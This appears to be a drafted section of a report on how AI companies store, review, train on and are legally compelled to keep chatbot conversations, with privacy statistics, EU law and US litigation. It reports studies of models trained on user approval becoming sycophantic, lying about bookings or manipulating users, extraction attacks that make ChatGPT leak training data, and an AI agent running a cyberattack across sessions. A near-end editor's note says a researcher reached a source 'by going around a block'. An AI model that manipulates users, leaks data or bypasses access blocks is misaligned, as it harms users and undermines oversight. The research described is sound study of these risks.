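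If a developer has trained a new model on some of the stored conversations used in deployment simulation, those conversations can lose their value as a test because the model has already learned good answers to them. Suppose the model fails 4 times in 100,000 on conversations it has trained on and 20 times in 100,000 on others. A test set with equal numbers of both would give a rate of 12 in 100,000, but users would see a rate of 20 after release.

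The risk is practical because the conversations in OpenAI's simulation came from the same users whose chats the company may train on. User settings don't separate testing from training, so OpenAI has to keep a list of the conversations it reserves for testing.

### Which remedies work?

Williams and colleagues tried to counter the effects of training on approval by mixing in examples of good behaviour from two public safety datasets, which in some runs made up as much as 75% of the training data. This had little effect on the harmful advice, but the models scored better on safety tests, so a company that relied on those tests would wrongly think it had solved the problem.

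Removing bad examples worked better. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini discard conversations it judged harmful, even if users had liked them. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. The trained model could still learn harmful habits from borderline cases that GPT-4o-mini didn't discard. In the booking task, it stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

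Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward, subtracting just enough from the reward of agreeing replies to keep training from increasing sycophancy. In the earlier example, where agreeing led by 0.2 points, the penalty would be 0.2 and the model would still agree with 20% of false claims. They prove that this is the smallest change to the result of training that prevents the increase. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this caused the behaviour to drift in every configuration. These results are good evidence for their diagnosis, but the remedy depends on recognizing when a user's claim is false, and it leaves existing sycophancy in place.

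Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose improving the data instead, by recruiting more representative annotators and checking that a dataset doesn't reward agreement where users are wrong. The differences between their three datasets suggest that the choice of annotators and instructions matters. But the datasets also contain different conversations, so the comparison can't show how much it would help to recruit better annotators.

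OpenAI promised in 2025 to test for sycophancy before each release, to block a release over a model's behaviour even if A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The first two promises directly address what went wrong, since some testers had noticed the problem but had no formal way to stop the release. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction is a less certain remedy. It would penalize advice that users later regret, and Jackson and colleagues at Cursor expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users judge a finished result. However, Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods get better at optimizing for long-term rewards.

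Model collapse has the best-tested remedy, which is to keep the original human text in every training set. A log also makes it easy to limit the share of synthetic text because it records which messages the model wrote, whereas developers have to guess with text from the open web. Some researchers also adjust the synthetic text itself. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) proposes a method that identifies the skills a model is weak in and generates new examples from its failures, with some added randomness to avoid repeating its most likely answers.

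A company could avoid inherited traits by training on answers from a model with a different starting point, but then it would no longer be training on its own model's logs. It can more easily test the new model for the old one's known faults, even after filtering them out of the data. To guard against manipulated votes, it could limit how much any one account contributes and check factual claims against other sources before training on them. Hillel and colleagues call for stronger defences. A limit per account would stop the lone user they studied, but not someone who controls many accounts.

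To protect an audit, the company needs to set aside all the conversations from some accounts before it trains on any logs. If it split conversations individually, a person who asks the same question every week could appear in both the training set and the audit set. The company also needs at least one grader that is never used to reward the model, and people to read some of the outputs that every grader has passed. It will need to replace the audit set regularly, because people's questions change and each decision based on the set's results tunes the model to it a little. Each new set takes conversations away from training, and these may well include the rare failures that engineers would most like the model to learn from.

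## What can happen to people whose conversations are kept?

A company that keeps conversations for audits or training also stores facts that many users would tell hardly anyone else. The harm this can cause depends on who can read the text and whether they can work out who wrote it.

### What people tell chatbots

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from more than a thousand paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A Llama model labelled the 1.24 million messages these people had written and found personal information in 34.5% of them. The definition is broad, and most of what the model flagged is fairly ordinary:

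| Kind of information | Share of flagged messages | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% | 108,000 |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% | 80,000 |
| Mental state, personality, mood | 11.6% | 50,000 |
| Physical health | 3.9% | 17,000 |
| Account credentials | 1.9% | 8,000 |
| Sex and dating | 1.7% | 7,000 |
| Mental health | 1.4% | 6,000 |
| Criminal records | 0.4% | 1,600 |

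*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) used histories from the same volunteers, so its results are not independent evidence. About 21% of the 179,057 conversations contained personal health information. Two-thirds of those were low-risk, for example mentioning an exercise routine or the user's age. But the model rated 3.6% of all conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk, for example because they combined a stigmatized illness with a precise location. Two people checked 200 of the model's labels and found 94% correct. The 200 cases came from the health categories, so the check doesn't show how many disclosures the model missed.

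The rates may not hold elsewhere. People may ask a chatbot about their health more often in countries where doctors are scarce or expensive. But someone with a painful secret in their chat history has a good reason not to donate it. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) cites earlier research that also found email addresses, health conditions and passport numbers in public collections such as WildChat.

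ChatGPT's memory feature gathers facts from separate conversations in one place. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 memory entries about 766 of the volunteers. About 41% contained health information, and in 95% of cases the user had not asked ChatGPT to remember anything. A passing complaint, such as a dry cough, could become a lasting entry in the user's profile.

Zaman and Hoque argue that memory increases privacy risk, but their ratings support this only weakly. The share of high-risk entries was almost the same as the share of high-risk conversations, and stigmatized conditions made up a smaller part of the health information in memory than in conversations. A better reason for concern is that a few entries can bring together details the user mentioned months apart. The study covers ChatGPT's older memory system, which OpenAI has since upgraded.

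### Project Lily

People read some of these conversations. On September 14, 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The article, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts.

The project aimed to improve the quality of replies. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, reviewers summarized what the user was trying to do, then criticized several versions of ChatGPT's reply and rated them from 1 to 7. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter less, use fewer emojis, sound more restrained and stop claiming human experiences, as in "as a chef, I like to...". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that reviewers flagged obvious mistakes but did not otherwise grade accuracy, and that safety checks were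 separate. A contractor could therefore read a user's conversation even if the user had written nothing dangerous.

Reviewers could see whole conversations but not usernames. They also saw a "user memories summary", which sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and roughly where they lived. OpenAI first ran the text through a model called Privacy Filter, which removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. The company conceded to 404 Media that the filter can miss unusual identifying details, or content that is personally significant in context, particularly in short conversations. In some conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote secret.

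404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer before publication but later pointed to a page that mentions human review to "improve model performance". Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that the EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them.

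Other companies also use human reviewers. Anthropic told 404 Media that it does so for users who have turned on its model-improvement setting, after removing account identifiers. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats, which it can then keep for up to three years. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but that those working on personalization may see some of it.

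Project Lily shows that strangers read intimate conversations that users probably didn't expect another person to see. This is itself a loss of privacy. A reviewer could also recognize someone and misuse what they had read, but IBTimes Australia's account of the investigation contains no such case.

### Breaches and accidental publication

Stored conversations can leak by accident. In March 2023, according to The Decoder, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats, and OpenAI took the service offline.

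In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem. Wiz's discovery doesn't show whether anyone else had already copied the conversations.

Users can also publish conversations by mistake. ChatGPT let people create a public link to a chat, and in 2025 many of these chats turned up in Google's search results without any break-in or storage failure at OpenAI. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a researcher's collection of them, which includes discussions of confidential contracts and of people's relationships. OpenAI switched off the feature, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI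 платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. This could not delete copies people had already made.

The web page around a chat can leak information too. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) tested 20 web chatbots with the prompt "pregnancy test near me". Two exposed the prompt's text in web requests, and ten exposed the address of the chat. An exposed address is most dangerous when anyone with the link can open the conversation.

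Every outside firm that handles conversations is another place they could leak from. Mercor, which processes payments for reviewers on OpenAI's Project Lily, was involved in a data breach that led Meta to stop working with it in April 2026. IBTimes Australia reports that the breach was not connected to the project, so it illustrates the risk but does not show that ChatGPT conversations leaked. A lawsuit can also bring in new readers. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) objects to the newspaper's demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

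The damage from any of these failures depends partly on how long conversations are kept. At a steady rate of use, a store that keeps them for three years holds about 36 times as many as one that deletes them after thirty days.

### How a chat without a name can identify its author

Companies use de-identification to limit the harm if someone does read a conversation. But a person can be recognizable from ordinary facts.

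Suppose a user writes that she is a vet in her early thirties and was up all night with her baby twins. She asks how to tell her employer that she is being treated for depression. The message contains no name, address or number, but a memory summary places her in a county of 200,000 people.

Say that 1 person in 5,000 there is a vet, which makes 40 vets. If 1 in 5 of them is in her early thirties and 1 in 40 has baby twins, and these facts are independent, the expected number of people who match is

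200,000 × 1/5,000 × 1/5 × 1/40 = 0.2.

So few people would match by chance that the probability she is the only one is roughly 82%. A reader who knows the local vets could recognize her from her job and twins, and would then learn about her depression.

To protect her, a company would have to remove or blur details of her job, age and children, as well as any names. Each removal makes the record less useful. A reviewer who doesn't know she is a vet can't tell whether ChatGPT's advice was suitable for someone who handles dangerous drugs at work.

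### What automatic redaction misses

OpenAI released a public version of Privacy Filter in April 2026. It looks for eight kinds of text: names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The vet's three identifying facts don't fit any of these categories. OpenAI says in its announcement that the filter is "not an anonymization tool".

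The filter also misses some of the personal information it is designed to find. On a standard benchmark of synthetic text, it found 98%. If it caught each identifier with that probability, independently of the others, it would have an 82% chance of catching all the identifiers in a conversation that contained ten (0.98^10).

OpenAI (2026) reports much lower rates for some harder tests in the model card, the technical description published with the filter. Developers wrote synthetic examples in which a clue came just before the identifier, as in "This is my home landline number", and others that contained the identifier alone. The filter found these shares:

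| Kind of identifier | With a clue before it | Without a clue |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 99% | 89% |
| Email address | 100% | 96% |
| Phone number | 92% | 32% |
| Date | 89% | 22% |
| Password or key | 71% | 36% |
| Street or other private address | 41% | 21% |
| All eight kinds | 86% | 58% |

The gap between the columns fits OpenAI's admission that its filter is more likely to miss personal details in short conversations, because they offer fewer clues. The filter also had trouble with unusual formats, such as digits spelled out as words, where it found only 67% of the details. It found 80% in Hausa, a language widely spoken in Nigeria, compared with 93% in Portuguese.

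These tests were deliberately difficult, and the specially trained version of the filter that OpenAI uses for its own work may do better. Still, the results show why a benchmark score of 98% doesn't mean the filter removes 98% of the personal details in real chats.

Zaman and Garimella tested what a model could infer even after a filter had done its job. They removed every message that a Llama model had flagged as stating the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then guessed facts about each user from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with a weighted F1 score, which takes account of both missed cases and false ones and equals 1 for perfect guesses:

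| Fact | Always guessing the commonest answer | Llama's guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The model needed only the first 5% of a user's messages in at least half of the cases where it settled on the right country or gender. Some clues were obvious, such as a Brazilian's use of Portuguese. In other cases the model relied on stereotypes, treating technical questions as a sign that the user was male and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. As a result, it mistook nearly half of the women for men and didn't place a single user aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

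The experiment did not link any users to names, so it doesn't prove that someone could identify them. But country, gender and age narrow the search, as the vet's job did. Wrong guesses can also do harm, for example if an advertiser uses them to decide who sees a job offer.

### Can a model repeat a logged conversation?

A conversation can also leak through a model trained on it. If the model learns to imitate the conversation too closely, it can reproduce the text exactly, which researchers call memorization.

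The chance that a model produces a particular passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. For a 50-token passage, that chance is about 0.5% if the average probability per token is 0.9, and about 61% if it is 0.99. A small increase in these probabilities can therefore make a rare leak common.

A developer can measure memorization by planting invented secrets in the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, proposed ranking all possible secrets by how probable the trained model finds them, then calculating

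exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted one).

A secret six-digit code has a million possible values. A planted code that ranks first among them has an exposure of about 20. One that the model has not memorized will rank around the middle, with an exposure of about 1. A company could plant such codes in its logs before training and check the finished model for them.

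Researchers often measure extraction, which is whether a model can be made to reproduce text from its training data. They give the model the beginning of a passage, commonly 50 tokens, and check whether it continues with the exact next 50. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) used a harder test. They generated text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and looked for outputs that seemed memorized. Of 1,800 candidates, 604 were copies of training text. These included names, phone numbers and online chats, and some appeared in only one training document.

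Later safety training did not stop models from reproducing their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It sometimes drifted into other text, and for about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 passages from its training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted most of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Private chats may be harder to extract, because a chat usually appears in a log only once, while the novel appears on the web many times.

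All of this work recovered web text or books. It shows that a model trained on logs could reveal a user's conversation, but it doesn't show that one has. Outsiders would also struggle to prove such a leak, because they can't compare a suspicious output with a private log.

A chatbot can expose private messages even if its model hasn't memorized them. In early 2021, users of Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, noticed names and addresses in its replies. Its maker, Scatter Lab, had collected people's private messages through another app, and the chatbot chose its replies from a store of real messages. The company had tried and failed to remove personal details, and South Korea's privacy regulator fined it. A product that looks up old conversations while answering can create the same danger.

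Removing duplicates from the training data is the simplest defence against memorization. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Deduplication helps less when someone describes the same illness in different words in forty conversations. It also needs to catch repeats within a document, because the text GPT-2 memorized from single documents was repeated within them. Even then, it only makes memorization less likely.

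Differentially private training guarantees that the model itself meets the mathematical limit described earlier. At each training step, software caps how much any one example can change the model and then adds random noise. Google used this method, with ε at most 2, to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that it released in September 2025. Google's tests detected no memorization.

The protection made the model less capable. Google compared its abilities to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The protection covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person, so, like Urania's guarantee, it protects frequent users less. A company could protect each user instead, but that would usually require more noise, or far more users to reach the same quality.

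## What must be kept, what must be deleted, and who may inspect it?

A company could reduce many of these privacy risks by deleting conversations sooner, but the law does not always allow it. In the European Union, the AI Act will require some organizations to keep AI logs for at least six months, while the GDPR bars them from keeping personal data longer than they need it. In the United States, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted.

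### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes logging duties on two groups of "high-risk" AI systems. The first, listed in Annex III, covers uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's summary. The second, defined through Annex I, covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The logging rules cover high-risk systems, such as a chatbot that an employer uses to interview and rank job applicants. A general chatbot is not automatically high-risk, so the rules don't require OpenAI to store every ChatGPT conversation, or a bakery to store every exchange with the assistant on its website.

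Article 12, which the European Commission's *Article 12* page reproduces, deals with what a high-risk system must be able to record. It has to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the events must be relevant to at least one of these aims:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- helping the provider, the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name, to monitor it after release
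- helping the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to monitor its operation

The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The article does not mention prompts, replies or reasoning traces.

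For the hiring chatbot, a log might therefore contain times, scores, errors and the recruiter's final decision. It may also need the text of each interview, though this is less clear. If the system ranked applicants lower when they mentioned a pregnancy, an employer could not find this fault from times and scores alone. It would need the text, or at least some record of what influenced the score.

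*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks, because many serious failures come from confusion over who does what, or from human checks that nobody really carries out. A log could show that a recruiter clicked "approve" without showing whether she had read the interview. The argument is persuasive as engineering advice, but Article 12 doesn't list fields for this kind of detail, and recording it would mean watching employees more closely.

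Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them:

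| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030, even without a change |

The third row could exempt many systems. An employer that installs a hiring chatbot in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design would not have to keep logs under the Act. How many systems are exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change.

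### What the GDPR limits

The AI Act leaves the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force. The GDPR applies to any log that contains information about an identifiable person, and three of its principles restrict what a company can do with that information. The company must collect the data for a specific purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. It may hold only the data that the purpose requires. It must delete or anonymize the data once the purpose no longer requires it.

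The GDPR does not set a maximum number of days for keeping personal data. A company might justify keeping chats for thirty days to detect abuse, and a few of them longer for an ongoing investigation. Neither reason would justify training a model on them. Storage, review and training each need their own justification, even when they involve the same text.

People can also ask a company to erase their data. The company must do so if, for example, it no longer needs the data, it obtained the data unlawfully, or the person withdraws the consent on which it relied. Exceptions include data that the company needs for legal claims and data that EU or national law requires it to keep.

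Each law has an exception for the other. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where another law requires storage. The sensible way to satisfy both is probably to keep a sparse record of events for six months and delete the full text earlier, unless it is needed to trace a fault. An employer can also replace applicants' names with codes and store the key separately. The record is still personal data, but someone who steals it learns less.

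The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. These were still under negotiation after the AI amendment took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### May a company train on its users' chats?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, it published *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, which deals with AI models trained on personal data.

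A company that doesn't ask for consent often relies on what the GDPR calls a legitimate interest. Under the opinion, the company must pass three tests. First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, such as developing a chatbot or detecting threats. Second, the company must need the data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way to achieve it. Third, the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the interest.

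The last test depends partly on what users can reasonably expect. A user may expect a chatbot to use her messages to adapt its answers to her, but not to change its answers to everyone else. The EDPB points out that users don't necessarily expect training just because a privacy policy mentions it. It also cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the EU's highest court doubted that "product improvement" could justify very extensive use of people's data, particularly children's. The opinion leaves each case to the regulators, so it neither approves nor forbids training on chats in general.

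### Why deleting the log doesn't change the model

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Later deleting a chat from the company's log and training set doesn't change those parameters. The EDPB's opinion warns that personal information may remain "absorbed" in them, even if nobody designed the model to reveal it.

The GDPR covers the model itself unless the model is anonymous. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about any person in the training set, or obtain such data through ordinary questions, even by accident. Regulators must consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use.

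They also have to consider people with direct access to the model, so filtering names out of its answers isn't enough to make the model anonymous. A model that anyone can download may need tougher tests than one that only a company's employees can use. The opinion cites two of the extraction studies described in the previous section.

If a company trained a model unlawfully, the consequences depend on what remains in it:

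- If the model still contains personal data, the original breach may also make it unlawful for the company to run the model.
- If another company runs such a model, regulators should ask whether it checked how the developer had obtained the data.
- If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the original breach should not affect its use.

The last rule could let a company keep the benefit of data it had no right to use, but regulators can still act on the original breach. They can fine the company or order it to erase the model or part or all of the dataset. They must consider whether the measure is proportionate, including whether the company could retrain the model instead.

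### How far can machine unlearning help?

Machine unlearning is a group of methods for removing the influence of particular training examples without retraining the whole model. Ideally, the resulting model would be the same as one trained without those examples.

A company can prepare for deletions before training by dividing its training data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. If a user's chat is in only one part, the company can delete it and retrain only the model trained on that part, which takes about 5% as much computation as retraining all of them.

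The saving can disappear quickly. If a user has 40 chats and the company has spread them at random, the expected number of models to retrain is

20 × [1 − (19/20)^40] ≈ 17.4.

Putting all of a user's chats in the same part solves this, but 100 deletion requests from different users would still affect nearly every part. The company could process requests in batches to save money, but people would then wait longer. The method is also a poor fit for large language models, because each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the data.

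The alternative is to change the finished model, for example by training it to give the unwanted text a lower probability. This is much cheaper and can make exact copying rare, but the model might still reveal the same fact in other words, or after someone trains it further. Too much of this training can also worsen its answers on related subjects.

A company can test an unlearning method on the planted codes described earlier by checking whether the model still assigns them unusually high probability. If it doesn't, that would be strong evidence that the method removed the codes, but weaker evidence that it would remove a real chat whose contents the model could paraphrase.

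The EDPB treats unlearning as a possible safeguard rather than a proven remedy. It suggests that companies let people report when a model has repeated their data, so that engineers can reproduce the problem and try to fix it. It also suggests that companies wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it. Waiting is more dependable, because deleting a chat before training takes almost no effort and keeps it entirely out of the model.

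### The New York Times and the deleted chats

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they want its logs to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge in New York who handles the disputes over evidence, worried that OpenAI was deleting too much data, the opposite of the European regulators' concern.

On May 13, 2025, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.*, ordered OpenAI to preserve from then on all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. Wang noted that the publishers' evidence suggested that a significant number of conversations had been deleted.

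Deleted chats matter because they may differ from the chats users keep. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 chats reproduced an article, and that users deleted half of those chats but only a tenth of the others. Among the surviving chats, the rate would be about 1 in 18,000, so the publishers would underestimate the rate of copying by almost half.

But the order affected vast numbers of people unconnected to the case. It also created a difficulty for OpenAI in Europe, because the GDPR's exception for legal duties covers duties under EU or member-state law, not those imposed by an American court. OpenAI could still have tried to rely on the separate exception for legal claims.

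OpenAI says that its duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, and that it then returned to its usual deletion schedule. It kept some of the data it had saved under the order.

### The demand for 20 million conversations

By then the parties were arguing over how many of the stored chats the publishers could examine. According to The Decoder (2025), the Times first asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million and estimated that anonymizing them would take about 12 weeks. It then proposed to search this sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, but Wang ordered it to produce all of it.

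In an objection filed on November 24, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to the claims, and that the publishers conceded this. On that figure, the publishers' side would receive 20 million private conversations, of which fewer than 2,000 would be relevant. OpenAI also cited a well-known law article on the failures of anonymization. Wang declined to change her order, finding that OpenAI's own measures would adequately protect users' privacy. OpenAI (2025) objected again on December 10, by which time she had extended the order to another group of plaintiffs.

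The privacy argument is reasonable, since removing names doesn't always hide who wrote a chat. But it is less convincing from OpenAI, because the company gives contractors de-identified conversations to read.

OpenAI's proposed search also had a weakness, because the publishers would have had to trust it to find everything relevant, including close paraphrases. Checking a sample of the rejected chats would have helped little. If the publishers' experts had read 3,000 of them and found nothing relevant, the upper limit under the rule given earlier would be 1 in 1,000, or about 20,000 missed conversations. That is ten times the maximum number of relevant conversations implied by OpenAI's own figure for the entire sample.

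On January 5, 2026, Sidney Stein, the district judge on the case, upheld Wang's orders, including her rejection of OpenAI's proposed search, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that Stein found Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Under this lenient standard, Stein did not have to decide whether handing over the whole sample was the best solution.

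In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, so they can show how often the model copied text without the filter. If they don't overlap with the 20 million logs already ordered, OpenAI has to produce 108 million in total, close to the 120 million the Times first requested. Wang had not yet decided at that point whether to grant the plaintiffs' request to penalize OpenAI.

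### Images that a provider must report

American law also requires providers to keep some material even when there is no lawsuit. When an online service learns of apparent child sexual abuse material, it must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and preserve the contents of the report for a year. The law does not require services to search for such material.

OpenAI uses software to scan the images that API customers submit for child sexual abuse material. If the software flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for a person to review, even if the customer has a zero data retention contract. If the software flags an innocent image by mistake, OpenAI may therefore store it and an employee may see it, although the customer expected OpenAI to discard it.

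The EU's amended AI Act gives providers another reason to look for abuse. From December 2, 2026, it will ban AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban will also cover systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The amendment's preamble lists abuse detection as one possible safeguard and suggests that providers with control over a system could track and report misuse within the limits of privacy law. It sets no storage period for the images or prompts.

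### Who can demand to see the logs?

The publishers obtained ChatGPT logs through a lawsuit, but outside researchers have mostly depended on a company's permission. OpenAI decided which records METR's investigators received after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic gave its research partners clusters and counts, not the conversations themselves.

European regulators will have stronger rights. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, an authority that gives its reasons can demand access to a high-risk system's automatic logs, to the extent that the provider controls them. The 2026 amendment gives broader powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI companies. The AI Office's remit includes most systems for which the same company or corporate group developed both the general-purpose model and the product built on it. This appears to include ChatGPT,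 even when it isn't used for a high-risk purpose.

The AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its data, and question its staff. It can appoint independent experts and auditors to help. It can also order a company to keep whatever data it considers necessary to check compliance with the Act. If a company refuses an inspection, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses.

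The AI Office could use these powers to obtain logs of real conversations, but only where the logs matter to a duty under the Act. It may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, and a national court may have to approve an on-site inspection. The AI Office can't recover what a company has already deleted. If a provider erases chats after 30 days and the AI Office learns of a problem after six weeks, an order to preserve them will come too late.

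### A chat that is both private and evidence

Suppose that an employer installs a chatbot in January 2028 to interview job applicants. In March, a woman in Lisbon mentions in her interview that she is pregnant, and the system ranks her low. In May she asks the employer to delete the chat. By then the employer has noticed that the system ranked several pregnant applicants low.

This could be a "serious incident" under the AI Act, which includes breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. If so, the employer has to inform the system's provider and the authorities. It normally has a month to answer the woman's request, and it should consider each copy of her data separately:

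| Copy | What the employer or provider should probably do |
|---|---|
| Automatic log of the time, score and recruiter's decision | Keep it for at least six months |
| Text of the interview | Keep one copy for the investigation and any legal claims, and restrict access to it |
| Copy used to improve the product | Delete it |
| Copy in a training set that nobody has used yet | Delete it |
| Model already trained on the chat | Check whether anyone could extract her data, then consider unlearning or retraining |

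The employer can't use the investigation as a reason to keep every copy. The exceptions to the right to erasure cover only what the employer needs for the legal duty or claim, so it should delete the evidence copy when that need ends. It should also pass her request on to the provider if the provider received the chat.

An employer that keeps a job applicant's chat interview should tell her why, because she may not know that the record could help her. Deleting it could destroy her best evidence if she wants to sue for discrimination. Under the GDPR, she can ask the employer to keep data she needs for a legal claim but stop using it for anything else.

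If nobody had noticed the pattern by May, the employer would still have to keep the automatic log until September, but it might have no good reason to refuse a request to delete the interview. If it deleted the interview, an investigator who arrived in June would find a low score and no explanation for it.

---

*Note to the editor, not part of the section: I left out Article 19 of the AI Act because the researcher reached its text by going around a block, and the notes say it needs your clearance first. Illinois's audit law, California's auditor registry and the embedded-evaluator pledges are missing because no page covered them. The GDPR's own provisions, the unlearning methods, the end of the preservation order and the US abuse-material rules (including OpenAI's image scanning) come from general knowledge and need checking.*

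## Must a provider store conversations to catch dangerous use?

A provider can't use a deleted conversation to recognize an ongoing attack. Yet many banks, hospitals and law firms want zero data retention (ZDR) contracts, under which the provider normally keeps no conversations. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite positions on whether customers could have these contracts for the most capable models. By November both companies had adopted much the same arrangement, in which the customer stores the text and software scans it.

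### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 accounts belongs to someone preparing a cyberattack, who asks a series of questions about login systems and network software. Programmers ask such questions too, so each one is only 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an innocent user. By Bayes' rule, each question multiplies the odds that the account is an attacker's by 1.5, provided the questions are independent:

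odds after n requests = (1/10,000) × 1.5^n

| Requests the system remembers | Probability that the account is an attacker's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% |
| 8 | 0.26% |
| 16 | 6.2% |
| 24 | 63% |

A system that forgets each request after checking it never gets past the first row.

Even a system that takes all 24 requests into account can be wrong. At a 63% probability of misuse, more than one in three accounts with this record is innocent. The requests also may not be independent. A hospital's security tester might ask 24 similar questions for one job. If those questions carry only as much information as eight independent ones, the true probability of misuse is 0.26%.

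An attacker can also keep the total low. If he spreads the 24 requests evenly over six accounts that nobody connects, each account reaches only 0.05%. If he sends one every two days, a 30-day log holds at most about 15 of them, which gives about 4%.

Real attacks can be spread across agents and sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* cites a September 2026 Anthropic report on an operation against roughly 50 organizations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

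### Does the system need the text?

The provider in the example doesn't need to store conversations. It could keep one number per account and multiply it by 1.5 after each request. Under ordinary zero-data-retention (ZDR) contracts, Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers, though not the prompts and outputs they checked.

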